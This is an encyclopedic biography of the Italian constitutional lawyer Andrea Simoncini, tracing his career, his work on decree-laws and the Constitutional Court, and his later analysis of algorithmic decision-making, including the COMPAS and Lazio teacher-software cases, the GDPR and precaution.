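# Andrea Simoncini, constitutional lawyer at the University of Florence: career and work on artificial intelligence

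## Legal training and university posts, 1986 to 2018

Andrea Simoncini is an Italian lawyer and full professor of constitutional law in the Department of Legal Sciences at the University of Florence. He writes about the sources of law (who may make binding rules, in what form, and which rules take precedence), constitutional courts and, more recently, how software that makes decisions about people affects their constitutional rights.

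### From the law degree to the chair

Most of the dates in Simoncini's career come from his University of Florence profile, which is published in Italian and English. He graduated in law from Florence on 23 October 1986, with the top mark of 110 *cum laude* and a thesis on how Parliament gathers knowledge (*L'apparato conoscitivo del Parlamento*). In September 1987 he won a funded place on the doctoral programme of the European University Institute (EUI), an international postgraduate university just outside Florence. The profile does not list a doctorate.

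Simoncini's first job, from October 1990, was as a technical officer for legal matters in a faculty of agriculture. In July 1991, after a public competition, he moved to Florence's Faculty of Economics as a *ricercatore* in public law.

The lowest Italian academic rank is *ricercatore* (researcher). Until the reforms of 2005 and 2010, this was a permanent job after three years' probation, according to EUI's *Italy, Academic Career Structure*. The ranks above it are *professore associato* (associate professor) and *professore ordinario* (full professor). A newly appointed full professor first serves three years as *straordinario* (literally "extraordinary"), which is in practice a probationary period.

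The university confirmed Simoncini as a researcher in July 1994, three years after he started. He became associate professor of constitutional law at the University of Macerata, in central Italy, on 1 February 2001, then *straordinario* there on 27 December 2002 and *ordinario* on 27 December 2005. The English version of the profile has "Full Professor" for both of the last two dates. The Italian version is the better guide, since the dates are exactly three years apart, the length of the probation. He therefore held the Macerata chair from 2002 and the full rank from 2005. On 1 November 2006 he returned to Florence as full professor, at first in the Faculty of Economics.

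Alongside constitutional law, Simoncini taught environmental law for many years, beginning in 1992–93 with exercises for students of plant-nursery techniques. He taught environmental legislation at the Faculty of Agriculture from 2000 and environmental law at the Faculty of Economics from 2006. In 1994 he joined the environmental law commission of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, and a year later the scientific committee of a regional park near Pisa. The United States government invited him to the country in June 1999 to lecture on nature conservation law. However, none of the books named in his university profile is about the environment, and those of his published arguments that can be followed in detail concern decree-laws and the Constitutional Court.

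### Assistant at the Constitutional Court

The Constitutional Court decides whether Italian statutes, and government acts with the force of a statute, comply with the Constitution. It has fifteen judges, who each serve a single nine-year term. The Court lists senior magistrates, full professors of law and lawyers with at least twenty years' experience as eligible. It started work in 1956, eight years after the Constitution came into force. Individuals cannot bring complaints directly to the Court. *Introduction. Dialogue as a Method*, by Barsotti, Carozza and colleagues including Simoncini, explains that the main route is referral by an ordinary judge who doubts the constitutionality of a statute while hearing a case. The Court's rules do not allow judges to issue separate opinions.

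From 1 May 2002 to 1 February 2003, Simoncini was *assistente di studio* to Ugo De Siervo, a judge of the Italian Constitutional Court. An *assistente di studio* prepares research for a judge, and "law clerk" is a fair English equivalent. Elisabetta Lamarque, cited in a paper on the court's website, describes this research as purely technical support that has to be reliable, complete and nonpartisan. *Andrea Simoncini*, a page by the Nanovic Institute, one of his later American hosts, mistranslates the post as "assistant professor".

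### The decree-law that never went away

Simoncini had been writing on decree-laws since at least 1997. Article 77 of the Constitution lets the government, in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, issue a decree that has the force of a statute at once. If Parliament does not convert it into an ordinary statute within sixty days, the decree is void from the start. Simoncini calls its rules "precarious" and warns against calling them temporary, because a temporary rule still governs what happened while it was in force, even after it expires.

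His monograph on the subject, *Le funzioni del decreto-legge* ("The functions of the decree-law"), was published in Milan in 2003. Chinni's *La decretazione d'urgenza tra abusi e controlli* (2012) draws on it. Simoncini then edited *L'emergenza infinita* ("The endless emergency", 2006), a volume of essays based partly on a 2004 conference at Macerata, with an introduction by De Siervo. Simoncini's own chapter, *Tendenze recenti della decretazione d'urgenza in Italia* (2006), resumes the monograph's argument and updates the figures.

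It starts with the early 1990s, when governments got round the sixty-day limit on decrees by reissuing them. When a decree was about to lapse, they published the same text as a new decree, and did so again sixty days later. One decree of 1993 was reissued 22 times. Each reissue needed its own conversion bill, and the bills clogged Parliament, so fewer decrees were converted in time and the government reissued more of them. Parliament tolerated this partly because amendments that only one chamber had passed would appear in the next reissue. Ordinary judges objected, however, and sent the Constitutional Court more than 120 referrals in little over a year.

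In October 1996, with judgment no. 360, the Court ruled that a government may not reissue a lapsed decree with the same content and no new grounds of urgency. Many scholars criticized the judgment because it also said that a conversion statute cures the defect. The Court can hardly ever review a decree within its sixty days of life, so this put most decrees out of its reach. Simoncini accepts the criticism on its merits but thinks it misreads the judges' aim. There were 71 decree-laws in force at the time, and striking them all down would have left a great many legal relationships without any rule. In his view, the Court wanted a judgment that politicians would obey, so it let them cure the defect through conversion. Politicians did obey the ruling. The government had issued 33 decree-laws in June 1996 alone, but in August 1999 Parliament converted the last one pending, and for a few weeks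 Italy had none in force for the first time since the late 1950s.

Simoncini contributed a different way of counting, which separated new decrees from reissued ones, when most people considered the problem solved. His monthly averages are as follows.

| Parliament | All decree-laws per month | New decree-laws per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1979–83 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 1983–87 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
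| 1987–92 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 1992–94 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 1994–96 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 1996, before judgment 360 | 34 | 4 |
| 1996–2001, after judgment 360 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2001–06 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The total in the left-hand column rises sevenfold and then falls by nine tenths. The right-hand column hardly changes, whichever coalition is in power. It stays at about four decrees a month, which Simoncini calls the "structural rate" of decree-making. His claim is a little too neat. He dates the steadiness from the 1970s, but the parliament of 1972–76 averaged only 2.4 a month, and he has to treat 1992–94 as a special case. Still, the pattern is hard to deny, and it is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Article 77, because real emergencies do not occur at the same rate under every government.

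Simoncini finds two uses for decree-laws. The first is maintenance, which involves little politics. The government extends a deadline, adds a forgotten transitional rule or corrects a figure, and it needs a decree-law because a regulation cannot amend a statute. The second use is highly political. A coalition that has struck a difficult bargain enacts it by decree before Parliament can reopen it. Both the Berlusconi government of 2001 and the Prodi government of 2006 set their own ministerial structure this way, as their first act. Both uses give the government speed and a certain date for the vote. Simoncini therefore redefines the decree-law, as used in practice, as a government bill that takes legal effect on the day it reaches Parliament. By his reckoning, one government bill in three was of this kind.

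By 2006 the Constitutional Court had said dozens of times that it would annul a decree-law that "evidently" lacked urgency, but it had never found such a case. Simoncini remarks that nothing is more obscure than this sort of evidence. The Court first annulled a decree-law on this ground in 2007, in judgment no. 171. Before that judgment, the President of the Republic had become the more effective check on decree-laws. President Ciampi sent conversion bills back to Parliament in 2002 and 2006, and both decrees lapsed when their sixty days ran out.

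Simoncini accepts that, because the President must give reasons in public. He is more worried about private bargaining between the President and the government before a decree appears, and he found a way to show that it happens. The preamble of decree-law no. 4 of 2006 gives 29 December 2005 as the date of the cabinet's decision and 10 January 2006 as the date of the President's signature. Twelve days is a long time for an urgent measure, and the newspapers had reported a dispute over a clause on port authorities. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the President objected to a breach of the Constitution or just disliked the policy, and only a breach would entitle him to intervene.

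Simoncini continued to work on the sources of law after he returned to Florence. In January 2008 he joined the board of *Osservatorio sulle fonti*, a journal on the subject. In February 2011 he spoke at a seminar in Florence about decree-laws that transfer matters from statute to government regulation. The Italian Chamber of Deputies later published the proceedings.

### Notre Dame and the Oxford book

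Simoncini's American career has been almost entirely at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana. He first went there in 2008–09 as a Fulbright lecturer, with visiting posts at the law school and the Nanovic Institute for European Studies. In autumn 2013 he was a visiting fellow at the Kellogg Institute, Notre Dame's institute for international studies, for a joint project with Mauro Magatti, *Europe: An Institution without a Society?* They studied how the European idea of civil society had shifted from a communal to a more individualistic one, and what that meant for the institutions of the European Union.

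Since 2014 he has been a permanent research fellow of Notre Dame's Center for Ethics and Culture. The post fits his interest in natural law, the view that some standards of justice hold whatever legislators decide. In September 2015 he lectured there on the legal thought of Pope Benedict XVI (Irish Rover, *A Voice for the Ethical Reasoning of Humanity*, 2015). In these years he also served on the University of Florence's evaluation board and, in 2015–16, on the national panel that graded Italian legal research. Outside the universities, he sat on the boards of Florence's opera house, a local bank and the body that runs the cathedral. His first papers on the internet and digital power date from the end of this period.

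Oxford University Press published Simoncini's best-known book in English, *Italian Constitutional Justice in Global Context*, in November 2015, though citations usually give 2016. He wrote it with Vittoria Barsotti, a comparative lawyer at Florence; Paolo Carozza of Notre Dame; and Marta Cartabia, who was then a judge of the Constitutional Court. The four present it as the first book in English to examine the Court in an international context, and it prints long extracts from judgments so that foreign lawyers can read the Court's reasoning.

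Barsotti and colleagues argue that the Court has a style of its own, which they call "relationality". Its judges cooperate with one another and with Parliament, the ordinary courts and the European courts. Barsotti and colleagues point to how the Court separates the text of a statute from the meanings a judge can draw from it, so it can strike down one meaning and leave the text standing. The Court's early history also encouraged cooperation. In its first years it mostly struck down Fascist legislation, which made it an ally of the new Parliament before it became a critic.

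*Giustizia costituzionale "Italian style"?* (2016), by the constitutional lawyer Tania Groppi, was the sharpest reply to the book. Groppi welcomes the book, though she notes that a political-science study of the Court had appeared in English in 2000, but she doubts the book's central idea. At that time the Court admitted no outside briefs, published no dissents and rarely cited foreign judgments, and lawyers at its public hearings merely repeated their written pleadings. Groppi often sees deference in what the book describes as cooperation with Parliament. She considers the Court's habit of leaving ordinary judges to interpret statutes in line with the Constitution a way to avoid trouble.

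*Dialogues on Italian Constitutional Justice*, a sequel by the same four authors, returns to the theme, and its main new example can be read for or against their argument. In 2018 the Court found the criminal ban on assisting suicide partly at odds with the Constitution and gave Parliament a year to change it. Parliament did nothing, and in 2019 the Court made the exception itself. Barsotti and colleagues call this a paradigm of give and take, though only the Court contributed. Simoncini's own earlier work also gives Groppi's suspicion some support. The 2006 chapter describes a Court that keeps threatening to annul decree-laws but hardly ever does, and he wrote that its restraint towards the politicians had "probably" gone too far.

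## The turn to artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2019

Simoncini's work on artificial intelligence grew out of his work on the internet. In *The constitutional dimension of the Internet* (2016), a working paper for the European University Institute, he disputed the idea that democracy grows in step with the internet. He looked at constitutions drafted with online contributions, web tools for participatory democracy, and political campaigns on social media. All of these helped democracy in some respects and provoked strong reactions in others. Some states, for instance, responded to the freedom of the web with a doctrine of "cyber-sovereignty". Before he turned to AI, then, Simoncini already wanted "reasonable and precautionary regulation" as an alternative to banning a technology or leaving it entirely free.

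A 2017 chapter, *Sovranità e potere nell'era digitale* ("Sovereignty and power in the digital age"), supplied the other main idea, which is that some power now comes from owning and using machines that run on algorithms, and that it resembles neither state power nor ordinary private power. Simoncini calls this cybernetic power in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("The unconstitutional algorithm", 2019), his main early work on AI.

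His first known talk on AI was at a seminar in Udine on 15 March 2018. The University of Udine's programme, *Soggettività, responsabilità, normatività 4.0* (2018), lists him as presenting "first considerations" on COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It also lists a talk by Samir Suweis, a physicist at the University of Padua, on AI and big data as a paradigm shift.

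That October the Italian association of constitutional lawyers held a conference on AI in Parma. It is unclear whether Simoncini spoke, because neither the call for papers, Associazione Italiana dei Costituzionalisti's *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto. Come regolare un 'mondo nuovo'* (2018), nor the notice by a Parma research centre, CSEIA's *Artificial intelligence and the law how to regulate a new world*, lists any speakers. He was probably there, because a footnote in his 2019 article credits a point to the closing remarks, and the article appeared in the journal issue for which the organisers had invited papers.

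The Udine talks led to a joint article by Simoncini and Suweis, *The Artificial Intelligence Paradigm Shift and Its Impact on Constitutional Law* (2019), which used COMPAS to show what machine learning means for judges. Older programs deduce their results from rules a programmer has set. A machine-learning program derives its own criteria from data, and often its programmers cannot follow them. It estimates how likely something is without explaining why it should happen. That is awkward for lawyers, who expect a decision to come with reasons.

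### From tool to decision-maker

*L'algoritmo incostituzionale* appeared in the *BioLaw Journal* on 28 February 2019. It begins with the myth of Oedipus, in which Oedipus and his father Laius both consult the oracle at Delphi and fulfil its prophecy by trying to escape it. The oracle is always right and never gives reasons. Following the jurist Sabino Cassese, Simoncini sees the two men's real fault as submitting their judgment to an unexplained prediction. He calls predictive algorithms the oracles of the twenty-first century.

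The legal argument starts from a distinction, going back to Aristotle, between an agent, who starts a course of action, and a means, which helps bring about the result but has no discretion of its own. Until recently, for example, nobody would have thought of holding a car responsible for a death. Much of the law depends on this distinction, including the rules on intent and negligence, the theory of administrative discretion, and the proportionality tests that constitutional courts use to assess whether a means suits its end. Simoncini claims that technology is ceasing to be a means, because people now use machines to make decisions as well as to carry them out.

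This happens directly when someone asks a machine for a decision or an assessment, and indirectly when people decide for themselves but get their information from machines. Simoncini considers the indirect route less visible and more important. A few very rich companies run the search engines and social media that seem to give everyone free access to knowledge. These companies profit from personal data and can steer what users choose.

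His main example is weak, however. Myanmar's military used fake Facebook accounts to stir up violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The military set the goal and used Facebook to achieve it, so the platform was still a means. The example would need evidence about how Facebook's own software selected which posts to spread. Simoncini spends the rest of the article on the direct route, using two court cases.

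### Loomis and the risk score

Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in February 2013. Prosecutors connected him with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Simoncini mentions only the driving offences, which makes the punishment look odder than it was. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision, and noted that COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community.

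COMPAS, which belongs to the private company Northpointe (now Equivant), estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's record, a questionnaire and other data. The company keeps the weighting secret. Loomis's lawyers asked to see how the program worked, and the court refused because the program was proprietary. They then argued that the sentence violated due process because Loomis could not know part of the reasons for it. They also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence and objected that COMPAS scored men and women differently.

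The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 because COMPAS had not determined it. The judge had independent grounds and was free to disregard the score. However, the court required that judges receive written warnings about the program's limits. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, after the federal government advised it that such tools could raise constitutional questions but that the score was not the only ground for this sentence.

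### Teachers and software in Lazio

The Italian case began with a 2015 school reform that left the Ministry of Education with a huge number of teachers to place or transfer. The ministry had a private company write software that assigned them to schools. A teachers' union, Gilda-Unams, asked to see the algorithm under the 1990 statute on access to administrative documents. The ministry refused, arguing that source code is not an administrative document and that intellectual property law protected the program.

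In 2017 the regional administrative court of Lazio ruled for the union (judgment no. 3769). It held that because the software decided where each teacher went, it was in substance the administrative procedure. Officials and teachers could not read the code, but the court reasoned that experts could explain it to them. It also held that intellectual property was no reason to refuse access. The judges added in passing that the ministry could use software here only because the law left it no discretion.

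The same section of the court went much further in 2018 (judgments nos. 9224–9230). The judges held that software must remain subordinate to the procedure and, however precise it becomes, can never fully replace an official who gathers the facts, hears the people concerned and weighs their interests. They based this on the Constitution's guarantees of equality, judicial protection and impartial administration, and warned of an "Orwellian" prospect.

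Simoncini finds the same non-exclusivity principle in the American and Italian cases, despite their opposite outcomes. Under this principle, an algorithm may not be the only basis of a decision that significantly affects a person. The Wisconsin court let the algorithm stay secret because it was not the sole basis of the decision, while the Lazio court made the ministry disclose an algorithm that had determined the decision alone. The 2018 rulings support his reading, but the 2017 judgment does not, since it accepted a fully automated decision where the law left no discretion.

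### The right to know

Simoncini then looks for general European rules on such cases in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". From these articles he derives the knowability principle, which gives a person the right to know that an algorithm is deciding about them and to understand its logic.

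He describes the right as general and absolute, but the text guarantees less. Articles 13 and 14 refer to decisions "based solely" on automated processing and require the information to be given "at least in those cases". A person whose judge had considered a score along with other factors could not confidently rely on that wording. Criminal courts, in any case, come under a separate 2016 directive.

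Machine learning raises a harder problem, because there may be no logic that a person could follow. Simoncini argues that even an accurate algorithm, if it affects rights, must be *razionabile*, a term he adapts from canon law to mean intelligible by ordinary rational standards. He appeals to a theory that legal rules bind people because they give them reasons to act, which makes it hard to explain why anyone should obey a decision that comes without reasons.

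But his two cases do not test this argument. The teachers' software applied rules that people had written. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of items such as age and past violence. Outsiders could not understand these programs because their owners kept them secret, and a court can fix that by ordering disclosure, as the Lazio court did. Disclosure would help outsiders much less with a neural network that has millions of learned weights.

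Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, comes closer to what Simoncini wants. It mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and says that fully automated decisions should not concern children. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whom Simoncini cites, had already argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. Simoncini still hoped that Italy's data protection authority would build on the recital.

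### Article 22 and the practical force of the algorithm

Article 22 is the GDPR's version of non-exclusivity. With three exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

| Exception in Article 22(2) | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| (a) The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | At least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision |
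| (b) EU or national law authorises the decision | Suitable measures, which the authorising law must itself lay down |
| (c) The person has given explicit consent | The same minimum as for contracts |

Simoncini lists consent as (a), contract as (b) and legal authorisation as (c), then writes that the minimum safeguards apply to all except (b). On his lettering, this would wrongly leave people with contracts unprotected. The slip does not affect his main complaint, that the exceptions are so wide that one wonders when the rule applies. He is especially scornful of consent, and calls the freedom to refuse it a fiction because people who do so have to do without Google or Facebook.

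Simoncini thinks the rule would fail even without exceptions, because of the "practical force of the algorithm". Once an automated system enters a human decision process, it tends over time to take over the decision, for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Following the algorithm spares officials the work of examining the case and giving reasons, and lets them present the result as neutral and scientific. Departing from it takes effort and exposes them to risk, like a doctor who overrules a machine's diagnosis. The person affected can rarely prove that an official merely followed the machine, since the official can always claim to have considered the case and agreed. Simoncini would therefore treat a decision as human only if the person making it can give their own reasons for agreeing with the algorithm, or at least explain its logic.

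This is the most original argument in the article, and a plausible one, but Simoncini supports it with little beyond the behavioural theory that people tend to stay with a default option. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) provides evidence against it. The study examined Kentucky, which had made judges consider a risk score before deciding on bail. Their decisions changed at first, but the algorithm's influence weakened over time as they drifted back towards their old habits. The practical force of an algorithm probably depends on who is deciding and how hard it is for them to disagree. A clerk with hundreds of files is likely to find disagreeing harder than a judge with a settled practice.

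Simoncini also looks for support in the Constitutional Court's rulings on automatic presumptions, which he calls the ancestors of algorithmic prediction. Italian criminal law used to presume that some offenders were dangerous, including people who had committed a crime while of unsound mind. The Court accepted this presumption in 1972 (judgment no. 106) because it thought common experience made further crimes probable. Parliament abolished the presumption in 1986 and required judges to establish dangerousness case by case. The Court had always held that judges must be free to look at the individual where common experience did not support a presumption.

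The parallel works well for software that decides alone, since in both cases a general rule about a group decides an individual's case. It works less well for COMPAS, because an absolute presumption legally binds the judge, while the Wisconsin judge was free to ignore the score. To bring advisory scores under the same case law, Simoncini has to show that the scores bind judges in practice, the claim for which he has the least evidence.

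### Discrimination and the COMPAS error rates

An algorithm can be open to inspection and leave the final decision to a human, yet still discriminate. Simoncini calls algorithmic non-discrimination the "missing principle" because the GDPR states it explicitly only in Recital 71, which asks for statistical procedures that prevent discriminatory effects. He traces the danger to the data, since a program that learns from an unjust society will turn existing conditions into a standard for how things should be. He calls such an algorithm structurally unconstitutional.

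His evidence comes from ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
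| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

Simoncini reports the top two rows, with 25% instead of 23%, and leaves out the last one. Northpointe's reply, by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), used that last row to defend the test. A higher-risk score meant nearly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, so the company considered the test fair.

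Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), with an equation that holds for any group:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the equation, *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of defendants scored as higher risk who reoffend (the last row of the table). FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program scored as low risk, and the false positive rate is the table's top row. In ProPublica's data, *p* was about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these values, the equation reproduces the 45% and 23% to within a point. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no program can equalise PPV and both error rates at once.

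Simoncini proposes correcting the data that go into the program, but accurate data would not remove the conflict as long as the rates of reoffending differed. Someone would still have to choose which kind of equality the law requires. Simoncini does not discuss that choice, although the company's reply and the proof were both available by 2019. He is still partly right, because the data record new arrests or charges, which depend on whom the police watch as well as on who commits crimes.

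Other Italian scholars were doing similar work. In December 2019 Casonato, in *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale*, used principles of the Italian Constitution to propose a right to know the rationale of an AI decision and a right to a decision that is not only automated. He also proposed a right to know whether one is talking to a human or a machine.

### Precaution, design and education

Simoncini doubts that existing rules are enough, so he turns to environmental law, which he had taught for many years. Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Simoncini adapts this into constitutional precaution, under which uncertainty about the harm a technology may do is no legitimate reason to leave it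 unregulated. He keeps the concern with irreversible harm but drops the condition that measures be cost-effective. He wants rules above the level of both states and ordinary statutes, to prevent violations of liberty that would be very hard to remedy once the technology had spread.

Precaution has to start early, because it is usually too late once a company has built and sold a system. Privacy law had already moved from remedies after the event to protection "by design" and "by default". Simoncini proposes a hybrid constitutional law, named after hybrid car engines. Engineers would build it into technology, and legislators would write it into rules. He borrows from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig the idea that the internet's real constitution is its code.

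He adds protection "by education", which means teaching scientists and engineers the reasons for privacy, liberty and comprehensible algorithms while they are still students. As a first step, he cites a 2017 statement by the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, which sets out seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability. It is a modest example, since the statement only "encourages" institutions to provide explanations. Still, he prefers it to the outside panels that companies such as Google were using to check the ethics of finished products.

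The best-known critic of strong precaution is Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar whose *Laws of Fear* (2005) Simoncini cites in a footnote but does not answer. Sunstein argues that every option carries risks, including regulation, so a strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids both acting and doing nothing and gives no guidance. People find it helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, if a court bans risk scores, judges go back to their own impressions of who is dangerous, which may be harsher or more prejudiced and are much harder to audit. Sunstein would keep precaution for potential catastrophes and otherwise use cost-benefit analysis.

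This criticism applies less to Simoncini than his slogan suggests. He writes that nobody can realistically stop technology from entering people's lives and that trying would be undesirable. His concern with irreversible harm is also close to the narrower kind of precaution that Sunstein accepts. But his own cases are poor examples of irreversible harm. The ministry could have moved a teacher again, and a higher court could have ordered a new sentence for Loomis, though it could not have given back time already served.

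A harm that Simoncini takes from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse at the end of the article fits better. People may hand over their tiring decisions one by one until their liberties, which nobody has violated, are useless to them. That would be very hard to reverse, but also very hard to measure, and Sunstein's method requires some estimate of a harm in order to weigh it.

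## Co-authors, research groups and teaching since 2019

Simoncini wrote his early work on algorithms alone, except for the article with Suweis. From 2019 he collaborated more, mostly through a research group of the International Association of Constitutional Law (IACL).

### The research group

The group is called Algorithmic State, Market & Society – Constitutional Dimensions. The University of Florence profile lists Simoncini as a co-founder and dates the group to May 2019, but that was the date of its first conference. The call for papers, IACL's *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, had already gone out in the group's name, with replies promised by 25 February. Some time before the conference, Todesco's profile of Oreste Pollicino, a constitutional lawyer at Bocconi University in Milan, also described the group as recently established (*The Legal Scholar Who Keeps up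 with the Times*).

Todesco names two coordinators, Pollicino and Amnon Reichman, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Haifa. IACL's conference programme *The Impact of Digitalization on Constitutional Law* (2022) shows that Pollicino was still co-chair in early 2022. Simoncini therefore helped to start the group but did not run it. The other founders were probably the remaining members of the first conference's scientific committee. These were Hans-W. Micklitz, who teaches economic law at the European University Institute (EUI), and Giovanni Sartor, who teaches legal informatics at Bologna and the EUI.

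Pollicino reproduced the group's aims in a Eurac Research blog post, *New Technology, Algorithms and the Rising of Private (Digital) Powers*. The group started from the fact that liberal constitutions protect people against the state, within the state's own territory. Large technology companies now hold comparable power and operate across borders, and courts review harm too slowly when software makes decisions in bulk. The group thought lawyers could either extend constitutional law directly to the platforms or rethink how it relates to private law, including the state's duty to regulate companies. It also predicted that the European Union (EU) and its member states would consider making companies explain the logic of automated decisions, a requirement close to Simoncini's knowability principle.

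The conference took place on 9–11 May 2019 at the University of Florence and the EUI. IACL's final programme (2019) lists 17 papers and four keynote speakers. The speakers included Marta Cartabia, Simoncini's co-author on the Oxford book, who was still a judge of the Constitutional Court, and Luciano Floridi, whose sceptical article on the right to an explanation Simoncini had just cited. Simoncini opened the conference with Pollicino and chaired the session on algorithms and democracy, where several papers dealt with automated decisions by public bodies. According to MediaLaws' *Preliminary Program*, the last morning was for planning "who does what and when".

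### The Cambridge volume

The main result was a book, *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, which Cambridge University Press published online in November 2021 and in print in 2022. Its six editors are Micklitz, Pollicino, Reichman, Simoncini, Sartor and Giovanni De Gregorio, then a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, who had handled the conference's correspondence. In the introduction, Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues describe the book as the outcome of the research group's work after the Florence conference.

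The table of contents supports this. People who had given a keynote or a paper in Florence wrote ten of the 16 chapters, and the editors wrote or co-wrote another four. The other two, on AI ethics around the world and on smart contracts, came from elsewhere. The book has three parts, on fundamental rights, on regulation and on the responsibilities of companies. In the acknowledgements, Micklitz and colleagues thank three funders: the European Research Council, the University of Haifa's centre for cyber law, and an Italian research project that Simoncini directed.

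The editors kept working together in the International Society of Public Law (ICON•S), whose council Simoncini joined in July 2019. In July 2022 he chaired a panel with the same title as the book at the society's conference in Wrocław, Poland. The panel drew on a three-year project among the speakers, according to the ICON•S notice *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society* (2022). ICON•S also has an interest group on "digital constitutionalism", the study of how constitutional principles apply to digital power. According to ICON•S's *Digital Constitutionalism*, the group's eleven convenors include all six editors and Erik Longo, with whom Simoncini wrote a chapter of the Cambridge volume.

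### Erik Longo and the joint chapter

Longo is full professor of constitutional and public law at Florence. He works on data protection, cybersecurity, disinformation and platform regulation, according to *Erik Longo*, a page by CMPF, the EUI's centre for media pluralism. Like Simoncini, he came to these subjects from an older branch of constitutional law. His doctoral thesis, finished in 2006, was about how Italy's regions protect fundamental rights, according to his *Curriculum vitae Erik Longo*.

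Simoncini and Longo probably met at the University of Macerata. By his own account, Longo arrived there as a research fellow in 2004, when Simoncini held the chair of constitutional law, and stayed on as a researcher and then associate professor. He spent part of 2012 as a visiting researcher at Notre Dame, Simoncini's American base. By the time the Cambridge volume came out, he was Simoncini's colleague in Florence.

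In *Fundamental Rights and the Rule of Law in the Algorithmic Society*, Simoncini and Longo (2021) argue that constitutions have always adapted to the power that people had most reason to fear. The chapter introduces the part of the book on fundamental rights. It repeats much of Simoncini's 2019 article, including the two routes by which machines take over decisions, but develops the historical argument more fully.

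At the start of the modern era, the danger was the king's physical force, and the answer was the rule of law, under which every power is subject to law. In the twentieth century, totalitarian states took away people's rights by statute, so the law itself became the danger. After the Second World War, European countries therefore adopted "rigid" constitutions that rank above ordinary statutes. Simoncini and Longo think digital technology has now created a third kind of power. Unlike physical force and legal command, which act on people from outside, it works from inside, by shaping what people know and want and eventually deciding for them.

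Simoncini called this "cybernetic power" in his 2017 chapter. "Cybernetic" comes from the Greek for "steersman", which shares a root with "govern". To show the scale of this power, they note that in August 2020 the five largest companies in the S&P 500, all technology firms, were together worth over $7 trillion, almost a quarter of the index.

The scheme helps to explain why a constitutional lawyer should care about search engines, but its third stage is only partly new. The totalitarian states of the second stage also worked from inside, through propaganda and control of the schools. The difference now is that private companies can do this separately for each user, and that users welcome the result.

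#### Freedom without a violation

According to the chapter, algorithms make it hard to recognise a violation of freedom. Lawyers normally look for a restriction imposed from outside and against the person's will. But people who ask a machine to decide for them have consented, and nobody has coerced those who decide for themselves based on what a search engine shows them. In both cases, people lose some control over their lives without any apparent violation of their freedom.

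The point about consent works for consumers but not for the public services the chapter is meant to introduce. It is the court that asks for a defendant's risk score, and Loomis objected to his. People who claim a benefit or live in a heavily policed district have no more choice. Simoncini and Longo write that "we" delegate decisions to machines, which hides the difference between an official who chooses to use a program and the person who has to live with the result. For that person the restriction is still unwanted and imposed from outside, so the older constitutional protections fit quite well.

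Their evidence on the second route is also weak. They write that more than 80 per cent of our information about the wider world comes from the internet, but in the footnote they say only that about half of Italians get information there. They also claim that platforms' algorithms are accurate only because they confirm what users already believe. But one of their examples is a driver who uses traffic information to choose which roads to take, and whether a report of roadworks is true doesn't depend on what the driver believes.

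#### Justice, policing and welfare

Simoncini and Longo's main concern for the rule of law in the chapter is that public bodies will stop giving reasons for their decisions, which would leave people with little to appeal against. They trace this risk to software that nobody can explain and to the practical force of the algorithm, which they call "practical appeal" here.

Most of the examples come from the chapters that follow. On justice, Simoncini and Longo discuss Frank Pasquale, an American law professor who opposes using software to speed up cases in courts and agencies. Pasquale thinks due process requires four things: a chance to explain one's case, a human judge, an explanation of the judgment and a way to appeal. He also relies on the American doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which stops a government from making people give up a constitutional right to receive a benefit. This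 doctrine addresses the problem of consent better than anything in Simoncini and Longo's argument, because it explains why signed consent may not be enough. Simoncini and Longo agree with Pasquale but consider legal theory insufficient. They also want computer scientists to take constitutional rights into account and officials to understand when to use the technology.

They describe programs that predict where crimes are likely so that the police can send officers there, and warn that these programs may make policing less effective and even discriminatory. Céline Castets-Renard, one of the book's authors, proposes that the police assess how a program affects human rights. Another, Francesca Galli, asks whether data-driven predictions weaken basic principles of criminal law, such as the presumption of innocence.

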